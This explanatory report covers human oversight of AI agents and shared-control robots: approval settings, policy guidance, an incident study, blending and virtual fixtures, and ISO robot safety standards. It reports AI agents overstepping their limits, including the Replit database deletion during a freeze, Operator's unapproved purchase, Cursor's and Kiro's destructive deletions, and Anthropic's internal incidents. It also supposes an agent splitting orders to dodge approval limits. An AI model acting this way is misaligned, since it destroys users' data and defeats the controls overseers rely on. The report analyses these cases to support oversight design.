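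Administrators can change which actions need human approval, so two people using the same product can have quite different protection under settings neither of them chose. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists up to four settings for workplaces: Always ask, Any changes, Important actions and Never ask. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that write data need human approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can change this. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. Saving an unsent draft in an online mailbox would therefore need approval from a Mistral user, and from a ChatGPT user under "Any changes" but probably not under "Important actions".

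### What the guidance asks for, and what the law requires

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. Human oversight is the last of ten principles for managing agents in its companion report. Bengio and colleagues assume that people can't approve every action in a long chain, so they ask for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Methods of oversight include approving actions beforehand, monitoring them live, reviewing them in batches, and using other AI systems to help check them.

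They also divide the responsibility. The developer should build the mechanism that makes an agent pause, and the organisation using the agent should decide when it pauses. If one agent passes work to others, whoever runs the coordinating system should keep oversight of the whole chain.

Singapore's own framework for agents comes closer to a rule. IMDA asks organisations to "define significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval", and Bengio and colleagues list its four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by users. Outlier behaviour is the least familiar of these because it depends on what the agent usually does. An order for one bottle of reagent might go through without approval, while a fifth in the same afternoon would need it. A fixed list of dangerous commands would not catch the fifth order. Claude Code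 applies a limited version of this idea when it returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks.

Bengio and colleagues would let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works well for frequent steps, where a record builds up quickly, but badly for rare, high-stakes ones. In the earlier example, the agent could discard samples without asking only if it made fewer than about one mistake in 4,500 discards. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a laboratory would have to observe about 13,500 discards without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was that low. Few laboratories will discard that many racks, and a good record at pipetting would not show that the agent can be trusted to discard samples.

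None of this is binding. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific agreement on research priorities rather than a policy document, and IMDA's framework is advice. OpenAI's guide has an effect only if developers follow it. Claude Code's defaults, however, apply even to people who have never read about them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is law, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires that people be able to oversee such a system, including by disregarding or overriding its output. This differs from requiring sign-off, because a person can have the power to override a step without the system having to wait for her approval. The requirement has also not taken effect yet. *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to December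 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system. The biologist's assistant would probably not count as high-risk even then, so she, her university and the company that made the assistant can decide whether it waits for approval before discarding anything.

### What 695 incidents show

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail the people around them. They started from 3,754 records in the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, two public collections of reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then removed duplicates and cases that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between an agent and people, which left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

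They sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and an incident could belong to several. They also coded each incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in every contribution the agent made, or high autonomy if the agent led the work while the person only delegated, approved or watched. Two of the researchers coded 139 incidents separately and agreed closely.

The most common type was the boundary violation, in which an agent goes beyond what the user thought she had delegated. There were 261 of these, 170 at low autonomy and 91 at high. Many of the low-autonomy cases have little to do with agents that take actions. In one, a student asked an image program to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The high-autonomy cases are more relevant here. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an earlier web agent, to find cheap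 eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. According to OpenAI's description, cited by Bengio and colleagues, Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, so this purchase went through despite a rule that covered it.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people reported and don't measure how common each failure is. Boundary violations make up 38 percent of both the high-autonomy and the low-autonomy incidents. These equal shares don't show that autonomy makes no difference, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed at either level, and failures that a company caught internally rarely reach a public collection. The search also missed relevant cases. In a random sample of 280 records that it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which would mean roughly 230 across all such records.

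In 60 incidents, people could see a failure but had no real opportunity to stop it, and 54 of those were at high autonomy. A system that takes many steps between human contacts can finish a harmful one before anyone reacts. But the study can't show how much sign-off would have helped. Its high-autonomy group includes both systems that wait for approval of their plans and systems that only send a summary afterwards, because incident reports rarely record the difference.

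### Written instructions and enforced permissions

The Replit deletion shows what can happen when a limit exists only as an instruction. The user, a company founder, had explicitly told the agent in conversation to freeze code and actions, but the agent still had the access it needed to change the live database. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's report: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze."

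A language model treats a prohibition much like the rest of its input. It weighs the prohibition against the task, the user's other requests and whatever it has read along the way, and it usually complies. That may not be enough over a long run. If an agent obeys a rule 99.9 percent of the time when breaking it would help finish the task, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 such occasions is 63 percent.

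Restrictions that a user states in conversation can also be lost. If a user tells Claude "don't push", meaning not to send code to the shared project, the auto-mode classifier blocks that action until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier finds the ban by re-reading the conversation, and the software may drop the message when it condenses a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee. Claude Code applies this rule before the classifier runs and enforces it even in bypass mode.

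When a limit is enforced outside the model, the program that carries out the action checks the limit, and the model's output cannot influence the result. An instruction lowers p, the chance of a wrong step in the earlier formula, while an enforced permission prevents the agent from taking that step. A separate version of OpenAI's *Computer use* requires the developer's own code to limit what the model's commands can do and to apply the permission rules.

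Enforced permissions fail too, usually because someone made them too broad. In another of the 695 incidents, a coding agent from Cursor was doing a routine task in a test system. It used an access token issued for managing internet domains that could also delete live data, and it erased the company PocketOS's production database and backups in about nine seconds. Rules that match particular commands can also miss some. Anthropic notes that in one optional mode Claude can run commands in forms that the user's rules don't match, so restricting what the agent can reach is safer than listing phrases it may not use.

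The Kiro outage shows that even required human sign-off can fail in this way. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, normally required two people to approve a change to its live systems. In December 2025 an engineer assigned Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person rule. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and a service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours. Wang and colleagues take this account from an entry in the AIAAIC repository, which summarises press reports, so the technical details are less certain than those from an engineering inquiry would be.

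By that account, the fault lay as much in the access rights as in the model's decision. The two-person rule was a real barrier, but the system treated the agent as the engineer. Under two of the ten principles in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an agent should have only the access its task requires and should have its own traceable identity. With a separate identity and ordinary rights, Kiro would have needed the same approvals as anyone else.

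Agents also overstep inside the companies that build them. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a remote server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent tried to change how a live database was organised by running migrations on it. Anthropic attributes each incident to the model taking initiative that its user had not intended. Since this has happened to staff at the company that trains the model, customers should not expect a sentence in a prompt to be enough to prevent it.

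An enforced permission can only express conditions that software can check. The biologist can set the robot to refuse any discard until she has signed, and no argument from the agent will change that. But she can't write a permission that means "discard the tubes unless someone still needs them", because the collaborator's phone call isn't in any record the software can check.

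## How do shared-control robots divide precise work with people?

A person and a robot can both contribute to a single movement. This divides work more finely than an enforced permission, where software allows or refuses a step and one party carries out all of it. Engineers combine the two contributions in three main ways. Blending adds the person's command to the robot's. A virtual fixture is a software boundary or guide that restricts how a tool can move. Division by dimension gives each party control of a different aspect of the movement, such as position or force.

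*Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues) reviewed 195 robotics papers published from 2020 to 2024. It found blending in 32, virtual fixtures in 14 and division by dimension in 10.

### Blending two commands

In a typical blending system, the software first estimates where the person is trying to go, usually from her movements so far and sometimes from her gaze. It then calculates the command that would take the robot there. Finally, it combines that command with hers:

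u = α u_human + (1 − α) u_robot

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, such as a velocity, and α is the person's share of control, from 0 to 1. Some writers use α for the machine's share instead, as Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) do in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*.

Suppose the biologist uses a joystick to steer the pipette towards a well ahead and to the right. She commands 10 millimetres per second straight to the right, while the robot's command is 6 to the right and 4 forward. If α is 0.25, the pipette moves right at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 millimetres per second and forward at 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3. She supplies the general direction, and the robot corrects most of her error. The software repeats this calculation many times a second.

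Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that adjust each party's share of control during a movement, according to the software's confidence about the person's goal or the distance to an obstacle. A wrong estimate of the goal can spoil the result. If the biologist is aiming for one well and the robot for the next one, 9 millimetres away, an even blend of the two target positions puts the tip on the plastic between them.

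Blending can also cause a collision when both parties have chosen safe paths. Suppose a bottle 60 millimetres wide stands between the pipette and the plate. The biologist steers to pass 50 millimetres to the left of the bottle's centre, and the robot plans to pass 50 millimetres to the right. Ignoring the width of the pipette, either path clears the bottle by 20 millimetres. Counting left as negative, an even blend gives

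0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 50 = 0,

so the pipette hits the middle of the bottle. Raising her share to 70 percent doesn't help, because the pipette then passes 20 millimetres left of the centre, and the bottle extends 30 millimetres on that side. With these measurements, the pipette hits the bottle whenever α is between 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging two paths is reliably safe only if everything between them is safe too.

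In practice, the biologist would probably see the pipette heading for the bottle and steer harder to the left. The robot might also recalculate its path and switch sides, but if it kept choosing the right, she would have to keep steering against it. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) describes a two-armed robot that avoids this problem. When the operator presses a grip button to override the robot, the operator's command replaces the blended one instead of being added to it. In the bottle example, an override would set α to 1 and the pipette would pass safely on the left.

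### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture is software that guides a robot's movement as a ruler guides a pencil. Someone defines a path or a forbidden region in the robot's coordinates. Each time the operator commands a movement, the software separates the part the fixture allows from the part it opposes. The robot carries out the allowed part and either ignores the rest or pushes back against the operator's hand.

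Suppose a guide runs straight down into a well, and the biologist moves the pipette down at 8 millimetres per second while drifting sideways at 3. A rigid guide allows the downward movement and blocks the drift. A softer guide that allows a third of the sideways movement reduces the drift to 1 millimetre per second. A boundary just above the bottom of the well would also stop the tip before it touched the plastic. The biologist still decides when to descend and how fast.

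A fixture needs an accurate model of the workspace, but not an estimate of what the operator wants. Hagenow and colleagues find that fixtures are used mostly where engineers can describe the task and its safe regions explicitly, as in some kinds of surgery. If someone knocks the plate 3 millimetres sideways after the robot has mapped it, the fixture will guide the pipette to the plate's old position. Some recent systems therefore adjust a fixture over time when its guidance turns out to be wrong. Others derive the fixture from several human demonstrations and vary its strength according to how much the demonstrations differed.

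Boundaries can correct some of the faults of blending if the software applies them after it blends the commands, as Chen and colleagues' robot does with its limits on workspace, speed and force. In the bottle example, both commands would pass separate checks because both paths are safe. A check on the blended command could stop the pipette in front of the bottle, provided the bottle was in the robot's model, but someone would still have to choose which side to pass on. The limits also apply when the operator overrides the robot, so she can move the pipette left or right but not through the boundary.

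### Position for one party, force for the other

When a person and a robot divide control by dimension, their commands don't need to be averaged because only one of them controls each aspect of the movement. Hagenow and colleagues describe one common arrangement in which a person steers a remote arm while software aims the camera. In another, the robot controls only the tool's alignment or the force it applies.

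Engineers can separate control of position from control of force by making a robot arm act like a spring that pulls its tool back towards a planned path. At a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, a person has to push with 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water, to move the tool 1 millimetre off the path. At zero stiffness, the person can move it freely. The motors can separately add a downward push of a chosen strength. With these two settings, engineers can assign positioning and pressing independently to the robot or the person.

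Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, used such an arm to test how a person and a robot should divide the work. The task imitated grinding damage out of a surface such as an aircraft fan blade. Manufacturers call this job "blending", which is unrelated to blending commands. Participants moved a rotary tool, mounted on the robot arm, over a screen that was covered in clear plastic and showed the damage as black rectangles. Pressing with at least 5 newtons removed the damage, and pressing harder removed it faster, up to 40 newtons. Pressing on an undamaged area created new damage.

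The 26 participants worked under all four combinations of human and robot control over force and position, with five trials in each and three damaged spots in every trial. The robot pressed at 40 newtons when it controlled the force and followed a programmed path when it controlled the position. When it controlled both, the participant supervised. The experimenters had programmed the robot to stray off the damaged area at fixed points, and it created new damage unless the participant pressed a button in time.

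| Position | Force | Median time | Median new damage (points) | Median frustration (0–100) | Median sense of autonomy (1–21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 110 s | 0 | 24 | 20.5 |
| Person | Robot | 113 s | 21 | 29 | 18.5 |
| Robot | Person | 109 s | 12,368 | 66 | 6.5 |
| Robot | Robot, with a person supervising | 91 s | 5,269 | 10 | 4.5 |

Each pixel could lose at most 100 points, so 12,368 points is equivalent to ruining about 124 pixels.

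The two mixed divisions took about the same time, but participants did significantly less new damage when they moved the tool and the robot pressed than when the robot moved the tool and they pressed. They also found the first division less frustrating and less physically demanding, and rated it more useful and satisfying. Mol and colleagues conclude that Fitts's old division still holds for this kind of work, with people judging where to act and machines applying a steady force.

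Fitts's list gives the right answer here, though perhaps for the wrong reason. The robot finished fastest when it controlled both position and force, so it could evidently position the tool well. Problems arose when a person had to supply the force for a movement the robot directed. Mol and colleagues suggest that participants then had to react to a path that might not match their intentions. A designer who compared human and robot skill at each function separately would miss this problem, because it arises only when the two functions are combined.

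Participants reported much less physical demand when the robot did the pressing, which matters to people who grind metal all day. However, neither mixed division was significantly faster or more accurate than working by hand.

The results for supervision are harder to interpret. The paper's discussion says full robot control caused the least new damage, but median damage was far lower in both conditions where the person moved the tool. Supervised results did vary less, and the middle half of them ranged from 3,993 to 8,156 points, compared with 0 to 11,866 for work done entirely by hand. The programmed errors probably explain much of the damage under supervision, because the robot kept grinding in the wrong place until the participant pressed the button.

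Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. All but four of the participants were men, the sessions were short, and the questionnaire about autonomy was new. The task also suited a robot that presses at a constant 40 newtons. If the right force depended on how the material felt, as it does when loosening a stuck lid, the person might well be the better one to control it.

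### Large movements for the person, precise ones for the robot

A designer can also divide work by the size of the movement. In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023) had 13 people operate a robot arm that they could see only through cameras. The arm copied the movements of a hand-held controller. Participants had to pick up three coloured objects in a set order and put each in the box of the same colour, which took six actions.

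In manual mode the participant did everything. In shared mode she moved the gripper near an object or box, and the robot made the precise grasp or placement. The software took the target to be wherever her gaze rested for more than a tenth of a second. Once the gripper was within 50 millimetres of the target, she pressed a button to let the robot act. In supervisory mode the robot made both the large and the precise movements in a planned order, while she confirmed its actions or took over to correct them.

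The shared mode in Lin and colleagues' study is close to what Sheridan and Verplank called traded control, because the person and the robot took turns moving the arm. The study's supervisory mode included a kind of sign-off, in which participants could correct a mistake only before they confirmed the grasp or placement.

In the first experiment the robot made no errors.

| Average result | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
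|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Distance the gripper travelled | 4.5 m | 3.1 m | 1.9 m |
| Estimated physical workload | 76% | 58% | 26% |
| Estimated mental workload | 77% | 50% | 33% |
| Visual engagement | 71% | 63% | 48% |

The researchers estimated mental workload from pupil size and eye movements. Supervision was the fastest and easiest mode, and 12 of the 13 participants preferred it. However, visual engagement, the share of the task participants spent looking at the targets and the inset camera view, was only about half in this mode. The inattention did no harm in this study because the robot made no errors.

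In the second experiment, the researchers planted one to three errors in every trial and left out manual mode. The robot went for the wrong object or box (a sequence error), missed the object (a grasp error), or put it down off target (a placement error). Shared control failed in 5 of 78 trials and supervisory control in 7 of 78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results imply that participants caught most of the errors. There were about 156 seeded errors in each mode, so if every failed trial contained exactly one missed error, participants stopped about 96 percent of them overall. The true figure could be lower, because a failed trial may have contained several missed errors, or higher, because participants' own mistakes also counted as failures. The errors were easy to catch because every trial contained at least one, and an empty gripper or an object of the wrong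 colour was visible on the screen.

When the robot became unreliable, supervision still gave better performance than shared control, but mental workload was now comparable in the two modes. Lin and colleagues think this was because participants had to follow the task more carefully to spot errors.

Even so, frequent errors did not always lead people to choose less robot autonomy. Of the 13 participants, 12 preferred supervisory control when errors were occasional. When errors were frequent, five still preferred it and five preferred manual control. Under supervisory control, participants tended to let the robot perform five or six of the six actions and took over only to make corrections, although some gave up on the robot and used it for just one or two. One participant said that high autonomy let them attend to other duties even when the robot was unreliable.

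People cared a lot about how much work a correction took. Twelve of the 13 were more willing to use the robot's autonomy when it missed grasps or placements, which a small movement could fix, than when it chose the wrong object. This preference is sensible if both kinds of error are equally easy to see. If the biologist followed it in her laboratory, she might leave the relabelling to the agent because wrong labels are easy to correct, even though they are hard to notice.

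Thirteen people is a small sample, though normal for this field. Among the papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed with more than two participants, the median was 10. Most of the thirteen were experienced video-game players, who may be unusually good at steering an arm on a screen. The large differences in completion time are probably real, but the even split over frequent errors would have disappeared if one or two people had answered differently.

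### Why the same ratio can describe different divisions

Chen and colleagues propose a way to describe how a person and their construction robot divide work, so that designers can compare different divisions. The robot drills holes in a mock-up of a building's outer wall, places a bracket and fastens it with screws. They break each job into subtasks and mark each subtask 1 if the person mainly controls it and 0 if the robot does. The average of these marks is the subtask allocation ratio, where 0 means full automation and 1 means that the person does everything by remote control. The table shows the division in the main experiment.

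| Job | The person's subtasks | The robot's subtasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | Select the target, approach, retract | Align the drill, drill | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Placing a bracket | Pick it up, select the target, approach, place | Turn the arm around, align | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |
| Fastening a screw | Pick it up, identify the hole, approach, steady the work with the second arm | Turn the arm around, align, fasten | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |

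Ten beginners operated the robot through a virtual-reality headset and controllers. With this division, they succeeded in 82 percent of drilling trials, 81 percent of bracket trials and 68 percent of screw trials. When they controlled everything themselves, they succeeded in 53, 4 and 3 percent, respectively. The researchers measured participants' reported workload only for drilling, where the division cut it by nearly half.

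The ratio depends on how many subtasks the person has, not which ones. There are ten ways to give the person three of five subtasks, and all ten have a ratio of 0.6. Chen and colleagues tested two of them. In the main experiment, the robot aligned the drill and the person withdrew it. In a separate series of trials, the robot and the person swapped these two subtasks.

| Drilling with a ratio of 0.6 | Success | Average tilt of the hole | Average time |
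|---|---|---|---|
| Robot aligns, person withdraws | 82% | 2.2° | 38.7 s |
| Person aligns, robot withdraws | 72% | 12.2° | 32.4 s |

The gap in success may be partly because operators in the main experiment could step in to recover from problems, while in the separate series every subtask stayed with its assigned party.

The separate series, in which the researchers gave the person one more subtask at a time, does suggest that alignment caused the crooked holes. The average tilt was 3.0 degrees when she selected the target and made the approach. It rose to 12.2 degrees when she also aligned the drill, and to 14.5 when she did the drilling as well. Alignment made far more difference than the other subtasks, although each adds the same 0.2 to the ratio.

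The last result in the series is less trustworthy. When the person also controls the drill's withdrawal, the ratio reaches 1 and the average hole depth drops from 49.8 to 31.2 millimetres. It is hard to see how withdrawing the drill differently could make the hole shallower. The figures for full remote control are also identical to those in the main experiment, which had different rules, so something other than the withdrawal may have changed.

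The ratio also depends on how finely someone divides the job. Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers list only three subtasks for drilling, one of them done by a human, which gives 0.33 instead of 0.6. In the biologist's laboratory, the ratio would be one in six whether the only subtask she kept was reading the inventory or discarding the originals, but only the second division would put her in charge of the irreversible step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that different divisions can share a ratio, and they recommend reading the ratio together with the list of subtasks.

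No ratio of automatic to human control was best in all conditions. When the lighting was good and the targets were where the robot's program expected them, full automation succeeded in 96 percent of drilling trials, compared with 82 percent for divided work. When an obstruction covered a quarter of the target area, the rates were 91 and 81 percent. When it covered three quarters, full automation fell to 33 percent, while divided work fell only to 73 percent. The operators' advantage came partly from being able to intervene, because they could correct the aim and try again and the automatic program could not.

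### What carries over to software agents

Blending human and machine inputs carries over poorly from robots to AI agents because most of an agent's steps are discrete. If the biologist wants to send a message and the agent plans to hold it back, there is no action halfway between. If they choose different recipients, their choices can't be averaged either. Quantities can be averaged, but the result may suit nobody. For example, the biologist may want one bottle of reagent because the laboratory needs only one, while the agent selects nine because the supplier discounts a box of nine. Ordering five would give the laboratory more than it needs without earning the discount.

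Combining two sensible plans can fail in the same way as averaging two paths around a bottle. Suppose the laboratory has the original tubes and a full set of duplicates, and needs to keep one set. The biologist plans to discard the duplicates, and the agent plans to discard the originals. Either plan is safe on its own, but if both are carried out, the laboratory loses both sets.

Traded control prevents this because only one party acts at a time. It needs a clear rule for the handover, and the override on Chen and colleagues' robot is a good model. When the biologist takes over, the software should cancel any discards the agent has queued, so that her commands replace the agent's.

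Designers also have to choose when control passes between the robot and the person. Hagenow and colleagues describe robots that hand over control at planned points in a task and robots that do so when their confidence falls. Planned handovers let people organise their time, but may call them to steps where they are rarely needed. Confidence-based handovers avoid this only if the robot can detect when it is in trouble. In the models that Pathak and Krishna tested, stated confidence did not indicate this, so planned handovers look safer for steps that could do serious harm.

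Fixed boundaries work well for software agents too, since an enforced permission limits an agent much as a virtual fixture limits a tool. Both can also become outdated. For example, if a rule forbids discarding rack 12 and someone moves the original tubes to rack 14, the rule no longer protects them.

A fixture can adjust a movement to the nearest one it allows, but adjusting a request this way is riskier in software. Suppose the agent has a $500 spending limit and orders twenty bottles at $40 each. If the purchasing system silently cut the order to twelve, the biologist might plan a week's work around eight bottles that would never arrive. The system should reject the order and show her the reason.

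Division by dimension partly carries over to AI agents. In the better mixed divisions for grinding and drilling, the person chose where to act and the robot supplied the steady force or the exact alignment. Similarly, a biologist could choose which tubes to discard or who receives a message, and the agent would handle the execution. But the robots' operators could usually see whether the tool was in the right place, whereas the biologist may choose tube 31 and watch the robot discard the tube labelled 31 without any sign that the label belongs on the tube beside it.

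## Who should hold the safety functions, the person or the machine?

Factories often assign safety-critical steps to the machine, contrary to the simple rule that they belong to the person. If someone walks up to a moving robot arm, a controller automatically slows or stops the arm, because it could hit them before a supervisor noticed the danger and pressed a button. Stopping the arm is a safety function, a machine function whose failure would immediately increase risk.

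### Separating the safety controller from the planner

Suppose the biologist's laboratory buys a full-sized robot arm to carry racks between benches. The agent plans where the arm goes. A separate safety controller measures how close people are and limits the arm's speed, whatever the agent has planned.

Engineers call a controller safety-rated if they have shown by a standard method that it very rarely fails in a dangerous way. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition requires the robot's safety functions to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. But level b, which allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours,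 is enough for robots whose moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms and which can't exceed 50 newtons of force or 250 millimetres per second.

Nobody has a comparable figure for a language model that plans a task, or for a person who supervises the model. Safety engineers don't count anything they can't rate as a safety function, even if it helps. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a two-legged robot with an onboard laser sensor that stops it in front of obstacles. They don't count the sensor as a safety function because they haven't established how reliable it is or whether it works independently of the robot's other systems.

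The planner doesn't need to know the safety rules, and often it can't, because manufacturers often hide the details from users, as Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*. They trained a neural network to predict how much the safety system would slow a robot during each possible next action, and the robot then chose actions with small predicted slowdowns. It finished its work significantly faster, while the safety system kept enforcing the same limits.

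The robot avoids slowdowns by working away from the person, which is safer anyway. A software agent that similarly learned to avoid approval prompts would be more worrying, because it could split a large order to stay under a spending limit and still spend just as much.

The agent must also be unable to change the limits. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires protection against unauthorised changes, as well as checksums, which are short codes that reveal whether anyone has altered the safety settings. In the laboratory, the agent's account should have no access to the safety controller's settings.

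### Keeping the robot at a safe distance

In speed and separation monitoring, the safety controller keeps enough distance between robot and person for the robot to stop before they touch. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer zone. The robot moves at full speed while both zones are empty. It slows steadily as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one.

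The size of the inner zone comes from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, which *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out term by term. With the safety margins combined, the protective separation distance is

v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + M.

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other. T_r is the reaction time, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop once it starts braking, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. M covers the distance a hand or arm can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it, plus errors in measuring both positions.

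The person's speed applies to the whole period because she may keep walking until the robot stops. In the example below, she walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The margins total 0.2 metres. The columns differ only in whether a sensor or a human supervisor has to detect her.

| | Sensor reacts in 0.1 s | Supervisor reacts in 1 s |
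|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during reaction and stopping | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 1 = 1.00 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.09 m | 3.43 m |

The person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 metres to the required distance between them. Assuming a one-second reaction is optimistic, because the supervisor would already have to be looking at the arm. If she took five seconds to look up and react, the required distance would be almost 14 metres.

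The controller can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest safe speed at the current distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. With the sensor and brakes in the example, the arm could move at about 0.5 metres per second when the person is 0.7 metres away, and would have to stop by the time she is 0.36 metres away. No supervisor could keep adjusting the speed this way as people moved around the room.

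The result depends on the numbers staying accurate. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the required distance between the robot and a person starts at about 1.9 metres. It rises to 2.86 metres when the robot reacts 60 milliseconds more slowly, its brakes weaken and its sensor readings become less certain. The weaker brakes account for 0.70 of the extra 0.96 metres. A person standing 2 metres away, who had about 10 centimetres to spare, is now 86 centimetres too close. People therefore still have to remeasure the braking from time to time, even though the machine does the stopping.

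### Limiting the force of contact

Keeping a metre away is impractical if the biologist has to reach into the arm's workspace all day. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch her, but only gently enough not to injure her. The controller limits the robot's speed so that it can't transfer more energy in a collision than the body part it hits can safely absorb.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the force on a hand must stay below 150 newtons and that the hand resists like a spring with a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. The energy limit is then 150² / (2 × 75,000) = 0.15 joules. If the hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and the robot arm is much heavier, the speed limit is √(2 × 0.15 / 0.6), or about 0.7 metres per second.

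This calculation applies when the hand can recoil from the blow. The 2025 edition treats clamping separately, because a hand trapped between the arm and the bench can't move away. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition sets force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. Pressure matters because a needle concentrates a small force on a tiny area, so an arm that is harmless when carrying a foam box may injure someone when carrying a syringe. The standard has therefore dropped the term "collaborative robot". According to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the standard's second part, only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program, can be collaborative.

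The edition also excludes medical robots but does not count laboratory automation as medical, so the biologist's arm could fall within its scope. According to its own text, it incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, so Hartmann and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the specification as fully absorbed. The rules for calculating separation distance are now in a mandatory annex, while the limits on contact are in an informative one.

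The older specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), is still on sale, and ISO lists it as current but due for revision. In February 2025, ISO abandoned *Robotics*, a proposed project to turn the specification into a full standard (stage code 00.98). A designer starting now should work from the 2025 standard.

### Who may stop the robot, and who may restart it

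Three controls stay with the person. The first is the enabling device, a three-position switch that a person holds while working close to a robot, for example to program it. The robot can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if they let go or clench their hand in alarm.

Another is the emergency stop, which is a back-up because it works only if somebody notices the danger in time. In Ding and colleagues' robot cell, the main protection is a light curtain, a row of invisible beams across the open side that triggers a stop when anything breaks a beam.

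People also control the restart. After any stop in that cell, the robot stays still until a person clears the opening or releases the emergency stop, and then confirms the restart on a control panel.

Either the person or the machine may therefore put the robot into a safe state, but only a person may release it. The rule is asymmetric because a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a wrong restart can crush someone. Suppose the biologist and the safety controller each miss one danger in 100, independently of each other. If both must permit a restart, they both miss only one danger in 10,000. However, the robot stops needlessly about twice as often, since either of them can stop it. The benefit disappears if the biologist confirms the restart only because the panel shows a green light, since her confirmation then just repeats the controller's output.

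The exception is the cell with the laser scanner, where the robot returns to full speed by itself once the person has left both zones. It can do this because the scanner covers the whole area around the robot, so an empty reading means that nobody is there. A light curtain detects only that someone has crossed it. A person who has walked through may be standing next to the arm with every beam intact, so somebody has to check that the area is empty before the robot moves again.

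Software agents can follow the same rule. The agent should be able to cancel or postpone a discard it has queued, but not to lift a hold that the biologist or another program has placed on the rack. Claude Code already works this way when it pauses after repeated blocks, because the user has to end the pause.

### When stopping is dangerous

All of this assumes that a stopped machine is safe. Making that true takes some engineering even for an ordinary robot arm, because gravity can pull the arm down when its motors lose power. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition requires the arm to hold a safe position during a power failure.

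A walking robot is a much harder case, because it falls over if someone cuts its power. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied this with a humanoid that carries small cubes between two workstations. Their safety system leaves the power on and sends a wireless command to stand still and keep balancing. The robot is also meant to stand still if the connection fails.

The system can use components and methods that meet the strictest industrial safety level up to the point where the command leaves the safety controller. After that it can't, because the robot's balance depends on the robot's own software, which runs on a computer that is not safety-rated. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the complete system is certified. It also mentions a learned monitor from other researchers, which estimates the probability that a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before a safe stop becomes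 impossible, but doesn't guarantee one.

Nobody could keep a humanoid upright by remote control, so giving that job to a person would not help. Until there is a certified way to stop a humanoid, the safest course is to keep people out of the area where it could fall.

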